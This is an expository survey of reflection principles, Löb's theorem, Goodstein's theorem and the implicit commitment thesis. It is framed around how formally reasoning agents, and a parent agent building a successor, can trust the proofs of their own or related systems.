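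### A proof that a proof exists

Sometimes an agent knows only that T proves Prov_T(φ), the statement that φ has a proof in T. Weaver's machine was in this position when the proof of A was too long to write out. To conclude φ, the agent must first infer that a proof of φ actually exists, and then infer φ from its existence.

Σ1-soundness justifies the first step for every φ, because Prov_T(φ) is a Σ1 sentence. Consistency does not, even when φ is 0 = 1. Cheng (2024) proves this for PA in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*. An agent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) cannot rule out that PA proves "PA is inconsistent". Ruling it out would prove that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. An agent that assumes PA is Σ1-sound can rule it out, because "PA is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence. If PA proved it, it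 would be true, but a Σ1-sound theory is consistent.

The assumption needed for the second step depends on φ, as in the table. Σ1-soundness covers both steps if φ is Π1, Σ1 or Π2. If φ is Σ2, the agent needs Σ2-soundness for the second step. Further layers, such as a proof that there is a proof that φ has a proof, add nothing to these requirements, because each layer is another Σ1 sentence.

If φ is Π1 and the agent does not care whether a proof of it exists, it can assume less than Σ1-soundness. Suppose T proves Prov_T(φ) but φ is false. Then T proves "not φ", and also proves that "not φ" has a proof in T. So T proves that both φ and "not φ" have proofs in T, and hence that T is inconsistent. Therefore φ is true as long as T + Con(T) is consistent, a condition Gödel mentioned on the last page of his paper.

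### Goodstein sequences

The gap between consistency and Σ1-soundness also appears in ordinary mathematics. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about sequences of numbers. The best-known kind starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, their exponents, and so on written the same way. For example, 266 is 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. Writing that number in the same way using powers of 3, changing every 3 to a 4, and subtracting 1 gives the one after. The sequence continues like this, and ends if it reaches 0.

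Starting from 3, we write 2 + 1, change it to 3 + 1 and subtract 1, which gives 3. Changing this 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. The base is now 4, which is larger than 3, so changing the base has no effect and the sequence counts down. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence starts at 4, which is 2^2. The next term is 3^3 − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60, 83 and 109. The term 26 equals 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2, and every later term also has the form x·b^2 + y·b + z, where b is the current base. Each step raises b by 1 and, if z is above 0, lowers z by 1. If z is 0, the subtraction borrows from y, or from x if y is also 0, and z starts again at one less than the new base. The base doubles between one borrowing and the next, so borrowing happens at bases 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on.

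At base 24, x falls from 2 to 1 and y rises to 23. After the base doubles another 24 times, x falls to 0 at base N = 24·2^24 = 402,653,184. y and z are then both N − 1, and they are not both 0 until base N·2^N − 1. The sequence therefore reaches 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. Kirby and Paris (1982) give this figure in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*.

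The sequence had to end because x never rises, y rises only when x falls, and z rises only when x or y falls. Goodstein's proof extends this idea to all starting numbers. It replaces the base in each term with the infinite number ω, so that 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1. The results are ordinals, which continue the natural numbers into the infinite. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

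*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) describes Goodstein's theorem as the statement that a specific program terminates on every input, which makes it a Π2 sentence. Goodstein's own version was more general, allowing the base to rise by any amount at each step. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) recounts that Goodstein originally claimed in his manuscript that number theory could not prove this version. The referee, Paul Bernays, objected that first-order number theory could not express it, because it concerns all infinite sequences of bases. The general version therefore does not belong in the table of goals. Goodstein removed the claim, and in 1982 Kirby and Paris proved that PA does not prove the theorem for bases that rise by 1.

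### From each sequence to all of them

For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. This is a true Σ1 sentence, so a proof could list the terms, although nobody could write out the list for 4. There are also more practical proofs. Kirby and Paris state that PA with induction limited to Σk formulas proves that the sequence is finite for every starting number below a certain tower of powers, whose height grows with k. Every number lies below one of these towers, but a single proof in PA uses induction only up to some fixed k, so it cannot cover every number.

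PA can also verify that this method yields a proof for every number. (It could not verify this for the method of listing terms until 0 appears, because it would first have to know that the list ends.) So PA proves:

for every m, Prov_PA("the sequence from m reaches 0").

*Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (Freund, 2016) describes methods of this kind for two closely related statements, one about colourings of finite sets and one about a very fast-growing function.

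An agent that reasons in PA therefore knows that every one of these sentences has a proof, but not that they are all true. Assuming ω-consistency does not let it infer "for every m" from the separate theorems. ω-consistency only means that a theory that proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on does not also prove that φ(n) fails for some n. PA is ω-consistent, so it does not prove that some Goodstein sequence runs for ever. A rule that allowed the inference to "for every m" would need infinitely many premises, and no computer could check a proof that used it. Kolmakov states the ω-consistency principle alongside the reflection principle. If T proves φ(n) for every n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is consistent with T according to the first principle and true according to the second.

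An agent that assumes PA is ω-consistent can still conclude that all Goodstein sequences are finite, but only because ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness.

Consistency gives the agent even less. The agent can conclude that PA never proves that a particular sequence runs for ever, but a sequence might run for ever without PA proving it. No other argument from consistency works either, because PA + Con(PA) does not prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose it did, and consider a program that takes a number m and computes the Goodstein sequence from m while also searching for a contradiction in PA. The program halts when the sequence reaches 0 or the search succeeds. PA would then prove that this program halts for every m, because either PA is inconsistent and the search succeeds, or PA is consistent and the sequence reaches 0.

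PA is consistent, so the search never succeeds and the program runs for at least as long as the Goodstein sequence. Rathjen explains that the length of these sequences is closely tied to a function that eventually outgrows every computable function that PA can prove to have a value for every input. So PA cannot prove that the program always halts.

The argument still works if we replace Con(PA) with any true Π1 sentence and search for a counterexample instead of a contradiction. Freund's 2020 paper extends it to true Σ2 sentences, since each follows from a true Π1 sentence about a particular number. An agent could therefore add every true Π1 and Σ2 sentence to PA and still be unable to prove Goodstein's theorem.

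Goodstein's theorem follows from the Σ1-soundness of PA. PA proves that, for every m, the sentence "the sequence from m reaches 0" has a proof in PA. All these sentences are Σ1, so if PA is Σ1-sound, they are all true. The agent cannot use a weaker assumption, because Goodstein's theorem also implies that PA is Σ1-sound. Taranovsky (2006), in *Goodstein's Theorem and Pi^1_1 comprehension*, notes that this equivalence is provable even in primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA. Cheng lists several other Π2 statements from combinatorics that are also equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA. PA proves every instance of each of these statements, but none of the general statements.

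## Adding the assumption as an axiom

A machine that acts only on formal proofs can use a belief about T only if that belief appears as a line in a proof. Its designers can therefore give it a stronger theory, made up of T and axioms, called reflection principles, which state that what T proves is true. If an assistant that reasons in T then reports a proof of A, the machine can derive A from Prov_T(A) and act on it.

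### Local, uniform and global reflection

The local reflection principle, Rfn(T), has one axiom for each sentence φ:

if Prov_T(φ), then φ.

The axiom for 0 = 1 amounts to Con(T). Weaver's machine needs only the axiom for its licence A. The parent that builds a successor needs the axiom for Safe(b) for every action b. Three local axioms are enough if there are three possible actions, but if the number of actions is unlimited, no finite proof can use all the local axioms required.

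The uniform reflection principle, RFN(T), is the schema "for every n, if Prov_T(φ(n)), then φ(n)" from Smoryński's theorem. One of its axioms covers all the parent's cases. Local reflection is the special case in which φ has no free variable.

Both principles can be restricted to a class of sentences, such as Σ1. An agent whose goals are all Σ1 or Π2 does not need axioms about Σ7 formulas, and each unnecessary axiom adds a risk of assuming something false.

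Adding the single sentence "every sentence that T proves is true" would be simpler. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, who introduced the terms "local" and "global" in 1968, called this the global reflection principle. But Alfred Tarski showed that no arithmetical formula True(x) holds of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If there were one, we could construct a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "not True(λ)", and λ would be true exactly if it were not true. The designers must therefore add a new predicate for truth to the language before they can state global reflection.

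However, arithmetic can define truth for one class of sentences at a time. *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) uses a separate truth formula for each Σn and each Πn. The formula for Σn is itself Σn, so its negation is Πn and the paradoxical sentence falls outside the class it covers. A single arithmetical sentence can then express that T is Σn-sound, which is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σn formulas.

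A new truth predicate needs its own axioms. Brauer (2022) points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that without them "true" could simply mean "provable in T", and global reflection would add nothing. Under Tarski's clauses, a negation is true exactly if the negated sentence is not, a conjunction is true exactly if both parts are, and so on. Halbach (2026) notes in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that PA with these clauses and induction for formulas containing the new predicate proves global reflection for PA.

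### From every instance to the general statement

Uniform reflection is equivalent to a schema that Halbach credits to Solomon Feferman:

if Prov_T(φ(n)) for every n, then φ(n) for every n.

Uniform reflection implies this. The converse uses a fact that, according to *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed in 1938 in work unpublished until 1995. For each particular number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ in PA, then φ", as in the earlier example about proofs that programs halt. The same holds for T, and T can verify that it holds for every p.

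1. Given a formula φ, let ψ(p, n) be "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)".
2. T proves that for every p and n, Prov_T(ψ(p, n)).
3. The schema, applied to ψ, gives ψ(p, n) for every p and n. (One number can code the pair.)
4. So for every n, if some p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n).

The schema is a finite substitute for the rule with infinitely many premises, because the agent needs only one proof that every instance is provable. PA has such a proof for the claim that every Goodstein sequence terminates.

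Ordinary induction amounts to a reflection principle. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites a theorem of Kreisel and Lévy that adding uniform reflection for primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) to PRA gives exactly Peano arithmetic (PA). For each n, PRA proves "if φ(0) holds, and φ(k + 1) holds whenever φ(k) does, then φ(n) holds" by applying the second condition n times, and PRA can verify that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection then gives the statement for all n, which is induction for φ. An agent that accepts PA has therefore, in effect, already added uniform reflection to PRA.

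### How much each principle adds

T + Con(T) is the smallest extension an agent might consider. By Gödel's second theorem it does not prove its own consistency, so the designers could add its consistency as another axiom, and repeat this for each new theory. Let T_0 be T, let T_(k+1) be T_k + Con(T_k), and let T_ω be the union of these theories.

Local reflection proves each of these consistency statements. It proves Con(T_0) directly. Suppose we have derived Con(T_k). If T_(k+1) were inconsistent, T would prove that T_k is inconsistent. By local reflection, T_k would be inconsistent, which contradicts Con(T_k).

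Goryachev's theorem states that T + Rfn(T), the extension of T by local reflection, proves the same Π1 sentences as T_ω. *Slow Reflection* (2016) gives references for two kinds of proof, one of which uses models of provability logic. Both rest on the same idea. Suppose T + Rfn(T) proves a Π1 sentence π using m reflection axioms, for the sentences φ1, ..., φm. Then T proves that if π is false, at least one of these sentences is provable in T but false.

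We now reason in T and suppose that π is false. Then one of the sentences, say φ1, is provable and false. Since "π is false" is Σ1, T also proves it, so T proves that one of the m sentences is provable and false. T also proves φ1, so it proves that one of the other m − 1 is provable and false. After m rounds no sentences are left, which gives a contradiction under m layers of "T proves that". Con(T_(m−1)) rules this out, so it implies π. For a goal with "never", m local reflection axioms therefore prove no more than m rounds of adding consistency.

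Local reflection does not help much with other goals either. If PA proves φ, it already proves the axiom "if Prov_PA(φ), then φ". If PA does not prove φ, then "no number codes a proof of φ in PA" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom. So everything that PA + Rfn(PA) proves follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, which together do not prove Goodstein's theorem.

An agent that chooses local reflection can usually limit it to the kind of sentence it cares about. Lev Beklemishev proved that any Σ1 sentence provable with local reflection is provable with the axioms for Σ1 sentences alone, a theorem quoted in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023). The same holds for each higher Σn and for Π2 and above. Π1 is the exception because local reflection for Π1 sentences is only Con(T), and the later consistency statements require the axioms for Σ1 sentences.

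Uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection. With it, we can repeat the derivation of Con(T_k) with k as a variable and prove by induction that every T_k is consistent, and hence that T_ω is consistent. If T + Rfn(T) could prove that T_ω is consistent, then by Goryachev's theorem T_ω could prove it too, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T_ω is consistent.

Kreisel and Lévy showed that adding uniform reflection to PA, written PA + RFN(PA), gives the same theorems as adding transfinite induction up to the ordinal ε0. This is the smallest ordinal larger than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all further towers of this kind. Every ordinal below ε0 has a finite notation built from 0, addition and powers of ω, so PA can code these ordinals as numbers and compare them.

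Transfinite induction up to ε0 is the schema "if φ holds for an ordinal whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then φ holds for every ordinal below ε0". Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves the corresponding statement for each fixed ordinal α below ε0. PA can verify that all these proofs exist, so uniform reflection gives the statement for every α at once, which is induction up to ε0. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) outlines the converse, that induction up to ε0 gives uniform reflection. We unfold a proof in PA into an infinite tree, using a rule with one premise for every number, and remove the detours through more complicated formulas. Induction up to ε0 then shows that every line in the tree is true, including the conclusion.

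A similar but weaker result holds for the local principle. Freund shows that, over PA, local reflection for Σ2 sentences is equivalent to induction up to ε0 for Π1 formulas whose only free variable is the one for the ordinal.

| Axioms added to PA | How many | A true sentence that remains unprovable |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | one | PA + Con(PA) is consistent. |
| Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on | infinitely many | PA with all these axioms is consistent. |
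| Rfn(PA) | infinitely many | PA with all the axioms in the row above is consistent. |
| Uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas | one | PA is Σ2-sound. |
| RFN(PA) | infinitely many | PA + RFN(PA) is consistent. |

Neither of the principles in the third and fourth rows implies the other. Uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas, which can be written as a single axiom ρ, proves Goodstein's theorem, and Rfn(PA) does not. Rfn(PA) includes the local reflection axiom for "not ρ", which PA + ρ does not prove. If PA + ρ proved it, it would also prove that PA does not refute ρ, and hence that PA + ρ is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

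### Repeating the step

PA + RFN(PA) cannot prove its own reflection principle, which the designers can add in turn. Let R_0 be PA, let R_(α+1) be R_α + RFN(R_α), and at a limit ordinal such as ω, let the theory be the union of all the earlier ones. This can continue through ω + 1, ω·2, ω² and beyond.

From stage ω + 1 on, the theory can depend on which program is used to list the earlier axioms. The new axioms at stage ω + 1 mention provability in R_ω, so stating them requires a program that lists the axioms of R_ω. Two programs can list the same axioms and still lead to different theories at the next stage, because the agent may not be able to prove that the lists are the same.

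In 1939, Alan Turing showed that for every true Π1 sentence π, there is a way of presenting the stages such that repeated consistency statements prove π by stage ω + 1. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh 2021) explains that Turing hid π in an unusual description of PA. In a simple version of the trick, a program prints the axioms of PA, and after each one it checks whether the next number is a counterexample to π. If it finds one, it prints 0 = 1. Since π is true, the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. But the sentence "the axioms this program prints are consistent" implies π.

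The agent can accept that sentence as a harmless statement about PA only if it already knows that the program never prints 0 = 1, which amounts to knowing π. Turing recognized this and called the theorem "of no value". One could prove Fermat's last theorem this way, but only by assuming it in the choice of presentation.

Turing also conjectured that repeated local reflection would reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Feferman refuted this in 1962. The earlier argument about true Π1 sentences applies at every stage, so repeated local reflection proves nothing that PA cannot prove from true Π1 sentences. But Feferman proved that the conjecture holds for uniform reflection. By his completeness theorem, for every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a presentation of the stages along which repeated uniform reflection proves φ.

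*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a short new proof of the theorem and sharper limits on how many stages are necessary. Feferman's construction stays within ω^(ω^(ω+1)) stages. The paper shows that, if any computable ordering of the stages is allowed, ω + 1 stages suffice for any true Π3 sentence and ω² + 1 for any true Π5 sentence. The new proof also makes clear why an agent cannot use the theorem to reach all truths.

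1. From any arithmetical sentence φ, a program can construct an ordering L that has no infinite descending sequence exactly if φ is true.
2. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one further step at the end, proves transfinite induction along L.
3. PA with transfinite induction along L proves φ.

None of these steps requires φ to be true. If the agent starts from "not φ" instead, it gets another ordering and a theory that proves "not φ". One of the two theories therefore proves a false statement. To tell which one, the agent has to find out which ordering has an infinite descending sequence, and that would settle whether φ is true.

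The agent also cannot look up a good ordering in advance. No computable presentation could prove all true Π1 sentences, since the resulting theory would be consistent and listable, and no such theory proves them all. Kleene's O is a standard system of names for computable ordinals, and Feferman showed that some paths through it lead to every arithmetical truth. But Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths.

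In practice, an agent could repeat the step only along orderings that it has already shown to have no infinite descents. Halbach says that someone who starts from PA can continue this way through at least every stage below ε0. If the starting theory is sound, so is every stage along such an ordering, because each new axiom is a true statement about a sound theory.

### What entitles the agent to the step?

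The stages are guaranteed to be sound only if T is sound, which is what the agent was hoping to establish. Turing described the added sentences as "seen intuitively to be correct". Feferman wrote that reflection axioms "express a certain trust" in the axioms that came before, and later that the acceptability of the larger systems is implicit in accepting the first. Walter Dean gave this idea its usual name, the implicit commitment thesis. It says that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements that the theory does not prove, such as its reflection principles.

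The natural argument for the thesis is that the axioms of T are true and the rules of logic preserve truth, so every theorem is true by induction on the length of proofs. An agent can carry out this argument formally for PA using Tarski's clauses. But Brauer objects that the commitment is then explicit, because someone who accepts both PA and the theory of truth can prove reflection. The open question is what justifies the theory of truth.

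Brauer's own argument does not appeal to truth. A sentence is mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds to doubt it. Suppose a person is certain of the axioms of T but has grounds to doubt "if Prov_T(φ), then φ". Then there is a plausible scenario in which the axioms prove φ but φ fails. In that scenario one of the axioms also fails, which contradicts the person's certainty of the axioms.

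This argument supports local reflection, but the parent agent needs uniform reflection. Brauer takes no position on uniform reflection, because the believer would apparently have to know that every number has a numeral, which seems to require ruling out nonstandard models. The argument is also hard to extend to axioms that someone has good but inconclusive reasons to believe. If justification always passed from axioms to their consequences, nobody could be justified in believing a theory that turned out to be inconsistent, since they would also be justified in believing that 0 = 1.

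Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, reach uniform reflection from two principles.

- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure demonstrably turns every proof in a theory U into a proof of the same sentence in T, then accepting T brings all the commitments of U.
- **Axiomatic reflection.** If a weak theory of syntax proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then accepting T commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

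Let U be T plus the axioms "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)", one for each p and n. T already proves each of these, as Gödel observed in 1938, so invariance applies. Every instance is visibly an axiom of U, so axiomatic reflection yields the general statement for all p and n, which is uniform reflection for φ.

A sequel, *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (Łełyk and Nicolai, 2023), shows that each principle adds little by itself. Invariance holds even if a theory's only commitments are its theorems. Axiomatic reflection, for a theory like PA whose axioms come from a schema, need not add anything that the theory doesn't already prove. The new strength comes from combining the principles, and an opponent can object to combining them. Someone who accepts PA because its induction axioms seem evident may not have the same grounds for accepting a list of axioms that also includes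 statements about proofs, even if the two lists have the same consequences.

Dean's objection to the thesis is that some people have a coherent reason to accept exactly one theory and nothing stronger. He calls such positions epistemically stable, and his examples are William Tait's finitism, which supports PRA, and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a privileged status. He also observes that reflection is equivalent to strong forms of transfinite induction, so by the theorem of Kreisel and Lévy, the thesis would commit anyone who accepts PA to induction up to ε0. Brauer does not find this implausible. He replies to the example of Tait's finitism that finitists have no description of PRA as a whole that they recognise as a list of statements they accept, but he concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in full generality.

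Several philosophers have therefore argued that the commitment depends on why someone accepts the theory. Nicolai and Piazza (2018) separate a fixed "semantic core", which everyone who accepts a theory must accept, from a variable part that may or may not include reflection. Castaldo and Głowacki, in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that someone who uses a theory only as an instrument takes on weaker commitments than someone who treats it as a foundation. The distinction matters for an agent because its designers may have chosen T for proving useful things quickly.

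Others ask for less than justification. Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh hold that accepting a theory entitles one to its reflection principles, which means having a default right to rely on them without an argument. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) applies a similar idea to consistency. Halbach replies that soundness proofs are not trivial, since logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating logical calculi. Cezary Cieśliński replaces truth with a notion of believability. *Reflecting on believability* judges this theory better than its main competitors, but argues that it cannot serve one of its purposes, which was to support the view that truth is an epistemically light notion.

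The most recent work is more critical of the thesis. In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Heck (2025) examines a selection of arguments for it and finds none of them convincing. Heck suggests that a soundness proof explains why a reflection principle is true and should not be read as an attempt to justify it.

Halbach's "overthinking objection" is that a reasonable theory may become inconsistent if one keeps reflecting on it. One of his examples adds to PA a truth predicate that applies even to sentences containing that predicate. Under its axioms, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not true, and analogous rules hold for "and" and "every". The theory proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't already prove, and it is a natural setting for proving that logic preserves truth. Halbach then adds global reflection for the theory, then for the resulting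 theory, and so on. After any finite number of steps, all the arithmetical theorems are true. But the union of these theories is ω-inconsistent, with respect to a formula that contains the truth predicate, and adding uniform reflection for the union produces a contradiction.

A defender could say that the starting theory was unreasonable, though Halbach asks what would make it so. The danger is also not limited to theories with a truth predicate. Dean restricts the thesis to ω-consistent theories. By Smoryński's theorem, this makes the first uniform reflection step safe, but it does not make the second safe. Let T be PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent", which is ω-consistent. T + RFN(T) is consistent, but uniform reflection for that theory implies that it is Σ2-sound. By Smoryński's theorem, T is then ω-consistent, and so is PA, which contradicts T's added axiom. An agent reasoning in T would have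 no warning of this after the first step.

Halbach also requires that the person accepting T be able to check any condition placed on it, and ω-consistency fails this test. He concludes that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On his account, people accept PA, quickly add a structure that satisfies it or a theory of truth, put together an informal soundness proof, and then forget the extra resources they used. If he is right, designers who are confident that PA is sound can still give their agent RFN(PA). But their confidence comes from their beliefs about the natural numbers, and the agent does not acquire it by accepting PA.

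## Why an agent cannot add the axiom for its own system

An agent that reasons in PA + RFN(PA) can act on a report that PA proves A, but not on a report that PA + RFN(PA) proves A. Its designers might try to remove this limit with a theory S consisting of T and the axioms "if Prov_S(φ), then φ" for every sentence φ. They can define S even though its axioms refer to S itself, but S is inconsistent by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

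### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that T proves equivalent to Prov_T(H). Does T prove H? In *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb answered that it does. T proves "if Prov_T(H), then H", and by Löb's theorem that is enough:

if T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ", then T proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability, called the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb obtained them by modifying more complicated conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939.

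- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov_T(φ). This holds because T proves every true Σ1 sentence.
- Distribution: T proves that if Prov_T("if φ, then χ") and Prov_T(φ), then Prov_T(χ). Joining the two proofs and adding χ as a last line gives a proof of χ.
- Inner necessitation: T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then Prov_T(Prov_T(φ))". This holds because T can carry out the argument for necessitation itself. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that it may fail in very weak theories, such as Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction.

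The proof also needs a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable in T, then φ". To build ψ, we say that a sentence has property F if its provability in T implies φ. Let β(n) be the formula "the sentence we get by putting n into the formula with code n has property F", and let b be the code of β. Then β(b) means that the sentence we get by putting b into the formula with code b has property F. The formula with code b is β, so that sentence is β(b) itself, and we can take β(b) as ψ. Other choices of F give G, H and the other self-referential sentences above.

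Suppose that T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ".

1. By the construction of ψ, T proves that ψ is equivalent to "if Prov_T(ψ), then φ".
2. By necessitation, T proves that this equivalence is provable in T.
3. By distribution, used twice, T proves: if Prov_T(ψ) and Prov_T(Prov_T(ψ)), then Prov_T(φ).
4. By inner necessitation, T proves: if Prov_T(ψ), then Prov_T(Prov_T(ψ)).
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves: if Prov_T(ψ), then Prov_T(φ).
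6. By our supposition, T proves: if Prov_T(ψ), then φ.
7. By line 1, the sentence in line 6 is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
8. By necessitation, T proves Prov_T(ψ).
9. From lines 6 and 8, T proves φ.

A shorter proof uses Gödel's second theorem. If T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ", then T + "not φ" proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so T + "not φ" is inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

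PA cannot prove these conditionals, even though they are all true. If T does not prove φ, then T + "not φ" is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent if we add Prov_T(φ). So there is a nonstandard model in which φ is false but has a "proof", which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* describes as having infinitely many steps.

### What the theorem means for the agent

A consistent theory T proves "if Prov_T(φ), then φ" only when it already proves φ, and the conditional then follows trivially from φ. So an agent that reasons in T can derive the conditional only when it doesn't need the conditional to prove φ.

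*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. A cautious mathematician might have claimed only that if PA proved the hypothesis, then it was true. If PA could prove even this claim, it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The theory S has such a conditional for every sentence, so it proves every sentence. Even one such conditional is dangerous. Suppose the designers of Weaver's machine add the axiom "if A is provable in T with this axiom included, then A". By Löb's theorem, the new theory proves A. The machine will then act without waiting for its assistant, whether or not A is true.

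The parent agent has the same problem. It wanted to prove that, for every action b, if Prov_T(Safe(b)), then Safe(b). If T proved this, it would prove the conditional for each particular action and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Safe(b) for each one. The successor could then find a proof in T that any given action is safe, even if it isn't.

### Asking for less

A weaker belief about itself does not help the agent, because by Gödel's second theorem no consistent T proves even the weakest soundness assumption, its own consistency (Con(T)). Since n-consistency implies consistency, no consistent T proves its own n-consistency either.

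Two agents cannot get around this by vouching for each other. Łełyk and Walsh point out that if T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T), then T proves Con(T). T proves that if T is inconsistent, then U proves that T is inconsistent, because this is a Σ1 fact. T also proves that U would then be inconsistent, since U proves Con(T). But T proves Con(U), so it proves Con(T). The same reasoning works for a longer circle of theories.

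Learning true facts helps an agent prove its system's n-consistency only if the facts are complex enough. Łełyk and Walsh quote Lev Beklemishev's result that an n-consistent theory T cannot prove its own n-consistency, even with the help of true Σ(n+1) sentences. Any such proof would use only finitely many of these sentences, so we can combine them into one sentence σ.

1. Suppose T + σ proves that T is n-consistent. This is equivalent to all of T's Π(n+1) theorems being true.
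2. "Not σ" is a Π(n+1) sentence, so T + σ proves that if T proves "not σ", then σ is false.
3. But T + σ also proves σ. It therefore proves that T does not prove "not σ", and hence that T + σ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T + σ is inconsistent. This is impossible, because an n-consistent theory is consistent with every true Σ(n+1) sentence.

When n is 1 and T is PA, this explains why PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, even with a true Σ2 sentence added as an axiom. The result does not extend to true Π(n+1) sentences, because the n-consistency of T is one.

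### A proof without self-reference

For 1-consistency, one proof uses no self-referential sentence and concerns the programs that T proves to halt on every input. Friedman (2009) outlines it in *344:Goedel's Second Revisited 2* and mentions that the philosopher Saul Kripke had also long known it.

1. List all proofs in T that some program halts on every input and outputs a number. Let e_n be the program in the nth proof.
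2. Let d be the program that, given n, runs e_n on n and adds 1 to the output.
3. If T is 1-consistent, its Π2 theorems are true, so every e_n halts on every input, and so does d. T can prove this conditional.
4. Suppose T is 1-consistent and proves that it is. Then T proves that d halts on every input, so d is on the list as e_k for some k.
5. Given k, d halts and outputs a number. By the definition of d, this number is 1 more than itself, which is impossible.

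T + "T is 1-consistent" therefore proves more functions computable on every input than T does. Friedman did not see how to prove the theorem for plain consistency without self-reference.

Weakening T does not let it prove its own 1-consistency. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, show that no Σ1-sound theory whose axioms a computer can list proves its own Σ1-soundness, provided that its language has a symbol for exponentiation. The result covers even theories weaker than Robinson arithmetic, because adding the true Π1 sentences supplies the arithmetic that the proof needs.

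### Soundness and definability

*A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) restates Gödel's second theorem as the claim that no sufficiently strong, Π1-sound, Σ1-definable theory proves its own Π1-soundness. For these theories, Π1-soundness is equivalent to consistency. A theory is Σ1-definable if a Σ1 formula picks out its axioms, so a computer can list them.

In this form, the theorem extends to theories whose axioms no computer can list. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) gives a short proof that a Π(n+1)-sound theory T with Σ(n+1)-definable axioms does not prove its own Π(n+1)-soundness. Suppose T did prove it, using the axioms φ1, ..., φm. Let U be the theory with these axioms and the true sentences "φ1 is an axiom of T", ..., "φm is an axiom of T". The added sentences are Σ(n+1), so U is consistent.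 U has finitely many axioms, so by Gödel's original theorem it does not prove its own consistency. But the argument used for T + σ shows that it does, which is a contradiction. So even an idealised agent that could look up every true Πn sentence could not prove its own n-consistency.

The definition of the axioms must not be too complex for the kind of soundness in question. Chao and Seraji construct a consistent theory with Σ2-definable axioms that proves its own consistency. They start from PA and go through all sentences, beginning with Con(PA). At each step they add the sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise add its negation. Given Con(PA), PA can prove that no step introduces a contradiction. But an agent cannot reason in this theory, because no computer can carry out all the consistency checks.

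An agent can also prove its own soundness because it has false beliefs about which axioms it has. A construction from Suzuki and Yokoyama gives an example with PA* (PA + "PA is inconsistent"). We can describe the axioms of PA* as "the axioms of PA*, if PA is consistent, and otherwise none". This description is correct because PA is consistent. But PA* proves that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that it has no axioms under this description. For each n, PA proves that the Σn sentences provable without any axioms are true. PA* therefore proves, for each n, that it is Σn-sound under this description, although one of its axioms is a false Σ1 sentence.

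### Knowing that every instance is provable

Löb's theorem is about conditionals that T proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory T could have a weaker property: whenever T proves "for every n, Prov_T(φ(n))", it also proves "for every n, φ(n)". T would not have to prove that this inference is correct. Weaver calls such a theory reflectively coherent. PA already has the corresponding property for single sentences, because it is sound.

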